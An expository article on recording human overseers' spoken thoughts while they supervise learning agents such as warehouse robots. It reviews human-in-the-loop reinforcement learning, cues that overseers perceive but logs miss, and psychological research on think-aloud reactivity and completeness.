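# Concurrent think-aloud protocols for people supervising learning agents

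## Why record what an overseer is thinking

A concurrent think-aloud protocol is a record of what people say when a researcher asks them to voice their thoughts during a task, without stopping to explain them. Psychologists built the method to study problem solving, and software designers use it to find out where people get stuck. Here the task is supervising a *learning agent*, a program whose behavior changes with the feedback, corrections or demonstrations it receives, such as one that drives a robot arm. The *overseer* is the person who watches the agent in real time and can stop, override or correct it. The agent trains on what the overseer did, but the overseer's reasons usually go unrecorded. Those reasons can matter a good deal, because people act on things the agent cannot observe.

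### The supervision loop

At every step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The overseer mostly watches, but occasionally blocks an action or takes the controls, which is called an *intervention*. Software adds the time of the intervention and the substituted action to the *trajectory*, the time-stamped record of what the agent observed and did. A training algorithm then uses that record to adjust the agent slightly, and the overseer goes back to watching it.

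In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this loop on Atari games. Their agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and such agents normally have to do something harmful before they can learn not to. So the team picked outcomes to treat as catastrophes (in Pong, letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own barriers), slowed the games down, and had two of the authors serve as overseers. The overseer saw the state of the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action looked catastrophic in that state, the overseer substituted a safe one and replaced the reward with a penalty. The team logged the state, the proposed action and a binary label for whether the action was blocked.

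After about four hours, the team trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those labels, and it replaced the human for the rest of training. No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which could happen in more ways. The death rate there was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

The four hours come out of a simple product: seconds per label, times observations per catastrophe, times the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong that was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or a little under four and a half hours. An agent that already mostly avoids the catastrophe attempts it about once in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would then take 110 days. A short version of the work, by Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in *Trial without Error*, gives four hours for about 40,000 frames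 of Space Invaders. At that rate a person would need 500 hours to watch all 5 million frames of training. (The paper prints 125, which is the number of four-hour shifts.)

Overseer time is expensive, and each decision yields only one bit. Wrong labels can also hurt performance. When an early Blocker for Road Runner failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20. One of their suggestions for reducing the overseer time needed is to add explanations of what caused the catastrophe to the binary labels. Each label would take longer to produce, but a classifier might learn from fewer of them.

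The same loop now runs on physical robots, where the overseer often takes the controls instead of only blocking. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the operator a 3D mouse while robot arms learned tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. The operator stepped in often at first and less as the robot improved, and most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence had an expert watch some of a robot's attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Their training procedure marks every corrective action as good, on the assumption that experts always correct well. The robot observes only three camera images and the positions of its joints and grippers.

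Each person also now supervises more robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people run twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the machines, resets scenes and signals when a robot needs rescuing, and a second person at a fixed station then takes over by remote control. A separate model is trained on the collected data to predict, from the robot's own observations, when a takeover is due. The floor operator can also hear the room and see behind the robot, so some signals may depend on information missing from those observations.

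### What the log leaves out

In the Atari games, the reason for a block is on the screen, so anyone who replays the frames can usually work it out. In a workplace, the reason may be missing from the recording. In an invented example, a warehouse robot has a forward camera but no microphone. An overseer standing nearby hears a forklift horn from behind the shelving and presses stop. The log shows only a clear aisle, the robot rolling forward at its normal speed, and the stop. The horn is a *hidden cue*, which is information that led the overseer to intervene but is absent from the agent's observations.

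What the robot learns from the stop depends on the algorithm, but in every case the camera image is all it can associate with the stop. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, trained a real mobile robot with a front-facing camera, much like the invented one. Their method ends the episode when a person intervenes and applies a penalty smaller than $\min(R)/(1-\gamma)$, where $R$ is the task reward and $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards. This penalty is worse than receiving the lowest task reward forever, so whatever the robot did just before the stop, given what the camera showed, loses value. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe a scheme in which a blocked agent receives a large negative reward and stays where it was, with no signal that a person rather than the environment was responsible.

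From a short log, a robot may learn to stop for the wrong reason. For example, if a yellow pallet happened to be in the frame when the overseer stopped it, the robot may now stop at yellow pallets. A long log corrects that error, but the robot may still be unable to tell when a stop is needed. Suppose forklifts come through one crossing on one pass in twenty, and the crossing looks the same to the camera every time. Any learner can learn only that there is a 5 percent chance of a stop there. It can either stop on every pass, needlessly nineteen times in twenty, or never stop and eventually meet a forklift. More logging only makes the 5 percent estimate more precise.

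Researchers on imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert, have studied this problem formally. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that the popular methods assume the learner observes everything the expert used to choose an action. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) work through a case with car horns. Three yes-or-no facts describe the traffic in front of, behind and beside a car, and each is equally likely to be true or false. A horn sounds when an odd number of them are true, and the right action is to respond exactly when it sounds. The human driver hears the horn and scores 1 every time. A learner that can't hear the horn but can observe all three facts can work out when it is sounding, so it also scores 1. If the learner can't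 see the traffic beside the car, its expected score drops to 0.5, the same as guessing, whatever rule it follows.

A missing sensor does no harm if the remaining ones carry the same information but can be ruinous otherwise, and telling which is the case requires knowing what cue the expert used. The expert's choices may also contain noise. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes information that only the expert observes from noise that affects both the surroundings and the action. If that noise can persist across all time steps, it can't be separated from what the expert intended using the recorded behavior alone.

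Recent robot experiments support this, though they used demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, rather than interventions. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), an operator standing in the room could see a block outside the robot's camera view and reached for it with the nearer arm. The recording showed which arm the operator chose, but nothing that explained the choice. The remedy was to bring the block into the camera's view before choosing an arm, and whether operators did this determined whether the trained robot succeeded.

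One solution is to limit the human to what the agent observes. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), operators who saw only the live stream from the robot's onboard camera produced substantially better policies (rules for choosing actions) than operators who watched directly, even though their driving may have been worse from a global point of view. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team had raters mark good and bad moments afterwards, on video shot from the agent's viewpoint. This restriction is sensible for teaching a skill but a poor trade-off for safety. An overseer who wears headphones will never teach the warehouse robot anything odd about horns, but also won't hear the forklift and stop the robot.

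Researchers can also infer some of an overseer's motives from the log itself. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all. People took over when the robot's progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. How bad its action was at that instant hardly distinguished these moments from the rest. Tests with a simulated overseer that intervened based on progress ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as trials with real people.

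But the rule describes a tendency, with one probability of intervening after a stall and another for all other times. The horn stop, which interrupts a robot that is working well, would be grouped with every other intervention under the second probability. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that intervention records preserve what triggered each takeover and what the correction was for. The overseer is the obvious person to supply that information.

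### Speaking during the task, after it, and to the robot

In a concurrent think-aloud session, the person overseeing a warehouse robot voices their thoughts almost continuously. They might say, "coming up to the crossing, fine, there's a horn, forklift," and press stop. A recorder captures the speech, using the same clock as the robot's log. Someone comparing the two can then see that the overseer was responding to a horn, which the camera couldn't detect, and can fit a microphone or leave those steps out of the training data.

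Thinking aloud differs from giving a spoken command. *HATS* (2026) describes a robot system in which speech recognition software detects words such as "pause", "retry" and "stop" and turns them into actions of the robot arms. Such a command is an intervention, and an engineer learns no more about the forklift from hearing "stop" than from the button press. Words spoken while thinking aloud are evidence about the speaker, and the robot does not act on them during the session.

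Concurrent think-aloud also differs from a *retrospective report*, an account of one's thoughts given after the task or event. The closest existing evidence on overseers' reasons is retrospective. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people four runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, allowed one intervention per run, and asked for their reasons after each run. Some answers contain information that a log lacks. One participant had a private rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds once the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Other answers mix the reason with hindsight. One novice wrote, "I could have intervened quicker," a judgment formed after the run that may or may not match anything the person was thinking while the robot sat still. With one intervention per run,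 participants had little to confuse. An overseer who steps in forty times in two hours and explains it all at the end has much more to reconstruct. Speaking during the task avoids this reconstruction, but it gives the overseer a second thing to do.

The modern method comes from the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, whose book *Protocol Analysis* appeared in 1984 and was revised in 1993. Early experimental psychology had relied on trained observers describing their own minds, but laboratories disagreed about what the observers found, and many later researchers rejected verbal reports. Ericsson and Simon argued that the problem was what researchers asked people to do. People have to produce something new when they describe or justify their thinking, but not when they simply say what is already passing through their attention. On this account, what they say in the second case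 is data about the course of thought and can be checked like any other data. Ericsson and Simon sorted verbal reports into three levels by how much extra processing the speech requires. They also held that people cannot voice what never reached their attention.

### The state of the direct evidence

Researchers have had people think aloud while supervising automated systems, but two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no experiment that measures how doing so changes a person's interventions on a learning agent. The searches did not cover PubMed or the wider web, so they could have missed a study in the human-factors literature. The closest result was *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), which examines what human observers infer about how a reinforcement learning agent learns and cites work on think-aloud methods. It does not examine when or why observers would stop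 the agent.

Jiang and colleagues come closer to the overseer's situation, but their robot followed a pre-recorded path and learned nothing. This kept the scene identical for all 27 participants, but real overseers have to deal with an agent that changes under supervision. A habit worth stopping quickly in the first half hour may be harmless by the second, and the overseer's reasons can change with it. The evidence on thinking aloud comes mostly from puzzles, driving and control tasks, where anything being supervised behaves much the same throughout the session.

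## Choosing instructions that leave thinking unchanged

An overseer who has to explain every decision to stop the agent may start to supervise differently. The recording then shows someone more careful or slower than usual, and the agent learns from the altered interventions. Psychologists call this *reactivity*, a change in thinking or performance caused by the demand to speak. Later experiments have mostly supported Ericsson and Simon's view that simply voicing thoughts doesn't affect accuracy, with some exceptions, but speaking usually slows people down.

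### What people can say without extra work

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, started from a model of memory simple enough for most psychologists of the time to accept. Sensory stores briefly hold sights and sounds. Within 50 to 100 milliseconds, a person can recognize part of this input by matching it to patterns in long-term memory. The result enters short-term memory, which holds whatever the person is attending to. It has room for perhaps four familiar items, so new ones soon push out old ones. Many items leave no lasting trace, because storing a new one in long-term memory takes about 8 to 10 seconds of processing.

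On this model, people can speak directly only about what is in short-term memory. They can name what they recognized but not the steps by which they recognized it. They have to retrieve anything in long-term memory into short-term memory first, and what they retrieve may be incomplete or mixed up with similar events.

Most adults recall that 3 plus 4 is 7 and have nothing more to report. When they multiply 17 by 45 in their heads, they can say the intermediate results aloud as they work, such as the 3 carried from 7 times 5 and the first product, 315. With enough practice, the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, which makes them much faster but impossible to report. This is a particular problem with experienced overseers.

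Ericsson and Simon's three levels follow from this model. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words, like the carried 3. This takes so little extra processing that it should not slow the task or change the order of their thoughts. At Level 2, people have to find words for what they're attending to, such as the path a robot arm is about to take. This should slow them down somewhat, and they may leave things out when the task gets busy, but they should still have the same thoughts in the same order.

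Level 3 instructions require the speaker to report something other than what they are currently attending to. The speaker may have to check each thought against a category, or work out something they weren't thinking about, such as a motive. This brings new material into short-term memory, where it can change what they think next. Ericsson and Simon give commentary driving, in which drivers report every traffic hazard they perceive, as an example of checking against a category. This request seems neutral, and many people would ask an overseer for something similar.

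The evidence available in 1980 mostly fit this account. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud and 20 worked silently while they learned which feature, such as size or color, distinguished pairs of letters. Those who thought aloud solved about as many problems but took about 50 percent longer, as expected at Level 2.

For Level 3, Ericsson and Simon relied on experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from peg to peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In 1962, Gagné and Smith had some players give a reason for every move. Those players needed fewer moves than the others and later did better on a harder version with six disks. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, players who stated their reasons only in their heads improved as much as those who spoke. So finding a reason changed the play, and saying it aloud had little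 effect. If that holds for overseers, a menu of reasons on their screen would carry the same risk of changing their thinking as a spoken question.

Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, added that people who explain are talking to a listener. They spell out compressed thoughts, correct themselves, and drift toward orderly strategies that are easy to explain. Someone thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 might instead say "carry the 2," then "one forty four," then "let's see." Researchers can use this difference as a rough check on a recording. An overseer who talks in complete, well-ordered sentences has probably slipped into explaining, whatever the instruction was.

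### The average across 94 studies

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) report in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints* that 47 of the studies, with 1,995 participants, tested thinking aloud at Levels 1 and 2, and another 27, with 875 participants, also asked for explanations.

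The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to explain did better than people who worked in silence. Hertzum and Holmegaard report that explaining accounted for 24 percent of the variation in performance, but they may have misread the result. Fox and colleagues expressed their effects as correlations, and a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6 percent of the variation (0.24 squared). Either way, the two kinds of instruction had clearly different effects, as Ericsson and Simon had predicted. Thinking aloud also made people slower.

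There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the average. Fox and colleagues acknowledged that few of the studies had set out to test for reactivity and that many had confounds. According to Hertzum and Holmegaard, participants in all of the studies did one task at a time, whereas an overseer may have to monitor several things at once. Some groups may also react even if most people don't. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a visual pattern. Younger adults gained nothing, and three other tasks showed no effect in either group. Nobody has a good explanation for the gain, and when the researchers tested whether speaking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, they found no evidence that it did.

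We can also infer little about speed from an average near zero. Taking longer usually does no harm when someone is solving a puzzle, but a learning agent keeps moving while its overseer looks for words. An overseer could stop the robot on all the right occasions but late each time, and each stop in the log would then line up with a later camera image than if the overseer had worked in silence.

Hertzum and Holmegaard's own experiment gives some idea of the size of the delay. Thirty-two people broke four-digit codes, half of them thinking aloud. On most of the tasks, a sound, a white square or both interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds, and they had to click on a bar and answer a simple matching question. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many codes they solved, but the think-aloud group took 3.71 seconds to deal with an interruption, compared with 3.38 seconds for the silent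 group. The think-aloud group may have noticed the signal later or been slower to switch tasks, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 meters per second covers half a meter in a third of a second. An overseer's delay could be shorter, because an overseer is usually talking about the thing that might go wrong, while the interruptions had nothing to do with the codes people were talking about. It could also be longer if the overseer has to break off in mid-sentence.

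Results from tests of websites and apps are similar. *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud*, by MeasuringU, a company that runs such tests, reports that thinking aloud makes tasks take about 20 percent longer. Completion rates barely changed in most of its studies, but one found a 24 percent difference in favor of working silently and another found a 23 percent difference in favor of speaking. Averaging those two results would show almost no effect.

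### Four tasks that tested the theory

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had already found the same pattern under controlled conditions. They picked four tasks for which Ericsson and Simon's theory implied different levels of risk. Unscrambling five-letter anagrams and choosing the better of two gambles, such as a 32 percent chance of $6.90 and a 54 percent chance of $4.30, looked safe because people do both with words or numbers and can voice their thoughts directly. Raven's matrices looked riskier because they require people to turn pictures into words, and so did adding three three-digit numbers in one's head, which already fills short-term memory.

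Twenty-four students did all four tasks, each under a different condition. They thought aloud in one condition, worked silently in another, and reported their thoughts immediately after each problem in the remaining two. That gave six people for each combination of task and condition, with 45 scored problems each. The table compares thinking aloud with silence.

| Task | Risk implied by the theory | Change in accuracy | Change in time per problem |
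|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between gambles | Low | Up 20 percentage points | 22% longer |
| Anagrams | Low | No reliable change | 44% longer |
| Raven's matrices | Higher | No reliable change | 7% longer (not reliable) |
| Mental addition | Higher | Down 14 percentage points | 7% longer (not reliable) |

The drop in addition performance fits the theory, since Ericsson and Simon had warned that speaking could disrupt tasks that load short-term memory heavily. The gambles are the real problem, because that task met every condition for safety and the instruction was simply to think aloud, yet people still performed differently. Russo and colleagues speculated that the students expected someone to hear their mistakes and so did the tedious multiplication instead of taking a shortcut. An overseer with a microphone might become more diligent for the same reason. That would be welcome in itself,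 but it would make the session a poor sample of ordinary supervision.

Thinking aloud helped with one task and hurt performance on another, but accuracy averaged over all four tasks did not change reliably. That average alone would make thinking aloud look harmless. Fox and colleagues' near-zero figure could also be an average of opposing effects, on a larger scale.

Six people per combination is very few for this experiment, even with 45 problems each. All the students also attended a practice session that previewed every condition, including a Level 3 instruction to explain why they had looked where they looked. The habit of explaining could have carried over into the think-aloud trials. Russo and colleagues compared scores before and after students did the main session with that instruction and found almost no difference (75.6 and 74.9 percent correct), but conceded that this could not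 rule out an effect of the practice session.

They also looked at *veridicality*, the degree to which what people say matches the thoughts they had. They could test this only for the reports given after each problem, by comparing them with the speech recorded during the task. When people had only their answer in front of them, they had forgotten a lot. Reports on Raven's matrices fell from 17.7 statements per problem to 4.6, and those on addition from 10.1 to 7.6. When people saw the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements, more than the people who had spoken while solving it, probably because they could work out from the problem what they must have thought. The paper's text describes this as a decrease, but its table shows an increase.

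Alternatively, the extra statements may have been real thoughts that people left out while speaking. We can't tell from this experiment, because it had no independent check on the speech recorded during the task. The result is still a reason to be cautious about having overseers comment on replays. An overseer watching a replay of a stop is in much the same position as a student looking at the addition problem again, and may report whatever reason seems plausible from the video.

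Ericsson and Simon did not answer these results point by point. In their 1998 article, a reply to a different critic, they held that no comparison had found that thinking aloud changed the sequence of thoughts when people were properly instructed only to voice them. They cited about 30 further studies from the 1993 revision of their book and argued that the supposed counterexamples involved describing or explaining. Ericsson (2002) similarly attributed *verbal overshadowing*, in which people who describe a face are then worse at recognizing it, to having to produce a prescribed description.

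This explanation works well for the faces, since nobody in those experiments was freely voicing their thoughts. It is less convincing for the gambles, because if every reactive result is evidence of improper instructions, no result can count against the theory. Russo and colleagues made the more practical suggestion of including a silent group in each new study to see whether speaking makes a difference. That seems the right default for supervision.

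### Later results on both sides

In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) used ten riddles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if you pass the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people say first. Of the paper's 201 participants, only the 99 in the first study bear on reactivity, because everyone in the second study thought aloud. In the first study, 47 people thought aloud and 52 worked silently, and the team detected no difference between the groups in how many riddles they got right or how often they gave the tempting wrong answer.

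That is mild support, because a comparison of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation and could easily have missed a smaller one. The team also compared scores and not speed, and word riddles suit thinking aloud about as well as any task could. The method was still useful because the recordings showed that some people who correctly answered "second" had first said "first" and caught themselves, while others got there directly. Their written answers were identical, much as two stops by an overseer can look identical in the log.

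In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) found that students who thought aloud interpreted fewer graphs correctly than students who worked silently. They gave 60 psychology students six line graphs, each showing how three variables were related. One group thought aloud while working out what a graph meant, and another studied it silently before giving an interpretation. The think-aloud group did worse even though the instructions asked them only to voice their thoughts and there was no time limit.

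Two more groups helped narrow down the cause. One thought aloud with no experimenter in the room, and the other thought aloud and then gave a summary. Both ranked closer to the ordinary think-aloud group than to the silent one, which suggests that neither the experimenter's presence nor the chance to sum up made the difference. Ali and Peebles called their results definitive, but that is too strong, because each group had only 15 people and the only reliable difference in the follow-up tests was between the silent group and the ordinary think-aloud group.

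Their scoring is also a complication, because they could measure performance only by what people said about the graph, and the silent group had time to prepare before speaking. This matters less for supervision, since software records when an overseer stops the agent, whether or not the overseer describes it well.

Watching a robot is mostly visual, so evidence about visual and spatial tasks deserves extra weight, but that evidence is mixed. Hertzum and Holmegaard cite a 2010 experiment by Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty in which thinking aloud lowered the share of spatial problems people solved but made no difference to verbal ones. If that result is right, Level 2 speech can make people less successful at a task as well as slower. However, Fox and colleagues' average effect stayed near zero when they adjusted for whether a task was mainly visual, and Raven's matrices, the visual task in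 Russo and colleagues' experiment, showed no reliable change.

*Methodological Issues in Judgment and Decisionmaking Research* (1993) comes closer to the overseer's situation because it had a second record to compare with the speech, a computer log of the information people looked up before making a judgment. Speaking affected how long they took, but not what they looked up or how accurate their judgments were. The unchanged lookups are stronger evidence that speaking left thinking unchanged than an unchanged score alone, since people can reach the same answer in different ways. A supervision log could provide the same check if it recorded where the overseer looked or which camera views they opened.

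### Five instructions for an overseer

The table sorts five instructions a robotics team might give an overseer. The last column shows what the overseer in the invented warehouse example might say when a forklift horn sounds behind the shelving.

| Instruction | Level | What it adds to the overseer's work | Possible speech at the horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever passes through your mind." | 1 for thoughts already in words, otherwise 2 | Voicing the current thought | "Fine, fine, horn, forklift." |
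| "If you are picturing something, put that into words too." | 2 | Finding words for an image already in mind | "Forklift, coming round the end there." |
| "Call out every hazard you notice." | 3 | Checking each thought to see if it counts as a hazard | "Hazard, forklift." |
| "Keep saying how confident you are in the robot." | 3 | Forming a judgment they might not otherwise make | "Pretty confident. Less so now." |
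| "Tell us why you stopped the robot." | 3 | Working out a cause and wording it for a listener | "A forklift was coming and the robot couldn't have known." |

Asking overseers to call out hazards gives them a search task. They may find more hazards and stop the robot more often, and they may leave out anything that doesn't seem like a hazard. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, and few people would call a stalled robot a hazard. The recording would then omit a common reason for intervening, and nobody listening to it could tell.

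Asking people to rate their confidence can change their performance. In an experiment by Double and Birney, older adults rated their confidence while solving Raven's matrices. The ratings improved the scores of people who already trusted their reasoning and lowered the scores of people who didn't, even after allowing for differences in ability. The researchers later traced part of the effect to the word "confident". The participants were rating themselves, so the result may not apply to people supervising a robot. But a hesitant supervisor who has to keep reporting doubts could plausibly become quicker to step in.

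The last instruction is the question designers most want answered, and it is a Level 3 request. The overseer has already pressed the button and now has to explain why. In the table, "a forklift was coming" may well report a thought the overseer had. The remark about what the robot could have known is more doubtful, because the overseer may have worked it out only because someone asked. Both parts of the sentence sound equally sincere on the recording. After a few such questions, the overseer may also start preparing answers in advance and favor stops that are easy to justify.

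Asking supervisors for reasons could improve their supervision. The Tower of Hanoi players planned better when they had to give reasons, and a team that only wants good labels might gladly accept the change in their thinking. But that puzzle had no time limit. Hertzum and Holmegaard describe a time-critical simulation of fighting a forest fire, in which people who gave reasons for their actions did worse than people who said nothing.

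Waiting until after the session to ask "why" helps less if the overseer knows the question is coming. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, some of the conditions in which people worked silently and reported afterwards also changed accuracy or speed. The students may have been memorizing things to say. A team can ask "why" after the last recorded session and treat the answers as separate, weaker evidence.

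The neutral instruction at the top of the table is therefore the best choice during the session. Its drawback is that people who aren't asked for reasons generally don't give any, as Ericsson and Simon noted in 1980. The recording will contain "horn, forklift" followed by a stop, and the designer has to infer that the thought led to the stop. Ericsson and Simon thought this was right, because the speaker should supply the thoughts and the researcher the theory. It also makes the inference explicit, so someone can test it, for example by checking whether the overseer stops the robot when a horn sounds and no forklift appears.

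Byrd and colleagues print the full instruction they used, and most of it would suit an overseer. They told people not to plan or explain what they said, and to act as if they were alone and speaking to themselves. They also told people to report everything and to talk constantly, and that part needs changing. Someone watching a robot roll down an empty aisle may have few thoughts worth the name, and pressure to fill the silence would push them into describing the robot's movements, which is Level 3 again if they weren't otherwise attending to them. A version for supervision might read:

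> Supervise the robot as you normally would. While you do, say out loud whatever passes through your mind. Don't plan what you say or explain it to anyone. If you need to act, act first and let the talking stop.

Any reminder during the session needs the same care. Hertzum and Holmegaard used "Keep talking," which doesn't specify what to say. Because "Please tell me what you are thinking," used by Russo and colleagues, is a request from a listener, it may lead participants to compose an answer for that listener.

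The final sentence of the suggested wording departs from Russo and colleagues' advice. They recommended telling people to give up speed first, then completeness, to keep their thinking natural, because a slower answer does no harm in most laboratory tasks. An overseer must respond quickly to do the job properly, so completeness has to be given up first. The drawback is that people are most likely to fall silent in the second or two before a stop, when the designer most wants to hear them.

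## Which intervention cues can be put into words

An overseer watching the warehouse robot says "aisle's clear, pallet on the left" and presses stop because one of the robot's wheels is grinding. This record has high veridicality, since both remarks match what the overseer was thinking. Its *completeness*, the share of the relevant thoughts or cues that a person says aloud, is low, because the overseer didn't mention the grinding, which is the only cue that would explain the stop.

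A researcher cannot judge either property from the recording alone. Checking completeness requires some idea of what the report should contain, which Ericsson and Simon infer from the task. If people could not have performed as they did without a certain piece of information, and they never mention it, their report is incomplete.

People may omit a cue because they never attended to it, because they attended to it but didn't mention it, or because they forgot it before reporting. Speaking during the task prevents most of the forgetting, but overseers still can't report cues they never attended to, and they may leave out others when they think faster than they can speak.

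Ericsson and Simon describe a mid-1970s experiment by Wilson that tested how much people leave out when they write down a rule. People learned a concept from examples, wrote down their rule on each trial, and sorted a test series. A week later, they and a set of strangers sorted the series using only the written rules. The learners' second attempt matched the strangers' sorting more closely than their own first attempt, so they had originally known something that they hadn't written down. Still, all the sorts agreed fairly closely, so the written rules included most of what the learners knew.

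The gap was widest midway through learning, which Wilson attributed to people holding complicated hypotheses that were hard to phrase. An overseer's idea of what a learning agent is likely to do wrong may stay complicated and hard to phrase for much of a session, because the agent keeps changing.

### Four cues for the same stop

A forklift that comes into view should be easy to report, because its name comes to mind as the overseer recognizes it or soon after. The overseer can't say whether they recognized it by its mast or its flashing beacon, and a designer who wants the robot to recognize forklifts might need to know. However, the overseer is most likely to say "forklift" when they have to think about what to do, because people thinking aloud tend not to mention information that leads them directly to the right action. The psychologist Karl Duncker observed this tendency, and Adriaan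 de Groot saw it in chess grandmasters.

Sounds vary more in how easily they can be put into words. According to Ericsson and Simon, a loud noise or a sudden movement at the edge of vision interrupts attention. The overseer can say "horn" but can't report how the horn drew their attention, and will give a patchier account of their thoughts around that moment than of an orderly train of thought. A motor whose pitch is slowly rising is harder to report because it has no ready name. Finding words for it is Level 2 speech, which takes time and is dropped when anything urgent comes up. The microphone may still pick up the motor even if the overseer never mentions it.

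An overseer who has watched hundreds of hours of robot driving may recognize a bad approach to a corner immediately. Only the result of that recognition reaches short-term memory, so the overseer has no intermediate thoughts to report, and a slower or more talkative overseer would be no better at explaining it. Trying to remember a name is different because each association takes at least several hundred milliseconds and may leave something in short-term memory that the person can say.

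As people practice a task, they can report less of how they do it. In a 1935 study by Rees and Israel, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple way. When an anagram had several solutions, they chose the one that fit the pattern, yet they didn't report noticing a pattern. They did notice the pattern when the scrambling was more complex. In a 1966 study by Dean and Martin, people who kept practicing word pairs for ten trials after mastering them reported fewer of the linking associations they had used to learn the pairs.

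Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found something similar in a task closer to supervision. Practice made people better at controlling a computer-simulated system but no better at answering questions about it. They answered the questions in writing after the task, so the result is evidence of what they could state later, not of what they were thinking at the controls. Still, it suggests that overseers won't automatically explain their decisions better as they become more skilled. A novice may even explain more fully than an expert why they stopped the robot, but have worse reasons for stopping it.

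The last case is a vague sense that the robot's arm is moving wrongly. An overseer who pays attention to this feeling can voice it, but probably only as a verdict, such as "don't like that." In a 1974 study by Klinger, people solving puzzles by hand spoke similarly, saying "Yep" or "Dammit" about attempts they never described.

An overseer who tries to say more may name the wrong feature. People in a 1965 study by Phelan learned to classify pictures but tended to describe features other than those that defined the categories. Duncan and Praetorius (1987) warn in *Knowledge capture for fault diagnosis* that putting process operators' expertise into words distorts it, as does having to state it in sequence. They propose judging how much knowledge a set of verbal rules captures by training people with it. An overseer's best description of an arm that slows down too late might be "It's wobbling."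 The timing of such a remark is probably better evidence than its wording, because it marks a stretch of movement that a designer can examine.

Some cues may never reach attention. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed experiments and concluded that people are sometimes unaware of the existence of a stimulus that influenced them. Ericsson and Simon replied that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask for information that people never attended to and so have to infer. This defends the truthfulness of what people say unprompted, but their reports would still leave out any cue they never attended to.

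### Drivers who had to brake

Banks, Harvey and Stanton (2014), in *What the drivers do and do not tell you*, had people think aloud in a driving simulator at the University of Southampton while pedestrians stepped into the road. Banks (2016), in *Human Factors Considerations in the Design and Development of Highly Automated Driving*, describes the study at length. Only three drivers took part, aged 23 and 24, each with at least six years' driving experience. After 30 minutes of training in the simulator and in thinking aloud, they drove through a simulated town for about 10 minutes.

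Five pedestrians stepped out so close to the car that the driver had to brake or swerve. Another 15 crossed far enough ahead that the driver didn't need to react. The experimenter prompted drivers who fell silent. Afterwards, the experimenter asked the drivers what had alerted them to each emergency and whether they had considered other ways to avoid the pedestrian.

Banks started with a coding scheme that followed a decision from monitoring the road to responding, but dropped the codes "select" and "decide" because nothing the drivers said fit them. Drivers reported a pedestrian walking out and described their responses in the past tense, as in "I've just had to slam on the brakes." They never said they were choosing between braking and swerving. Ericsson and Simon's theory implies this if the sight of a pedestrian directly triggers a practiced response. But the drivers may also have made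 a choice and been too busy to say so, and we can't tell from their speech which explanation is right.

The coded speech from the drives contained 356 statements, 164 of them about the road or the information the driver was using. Only five appear to have given a reason for an action. The later interviews produced 55 statements but covered only the five emergencies, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

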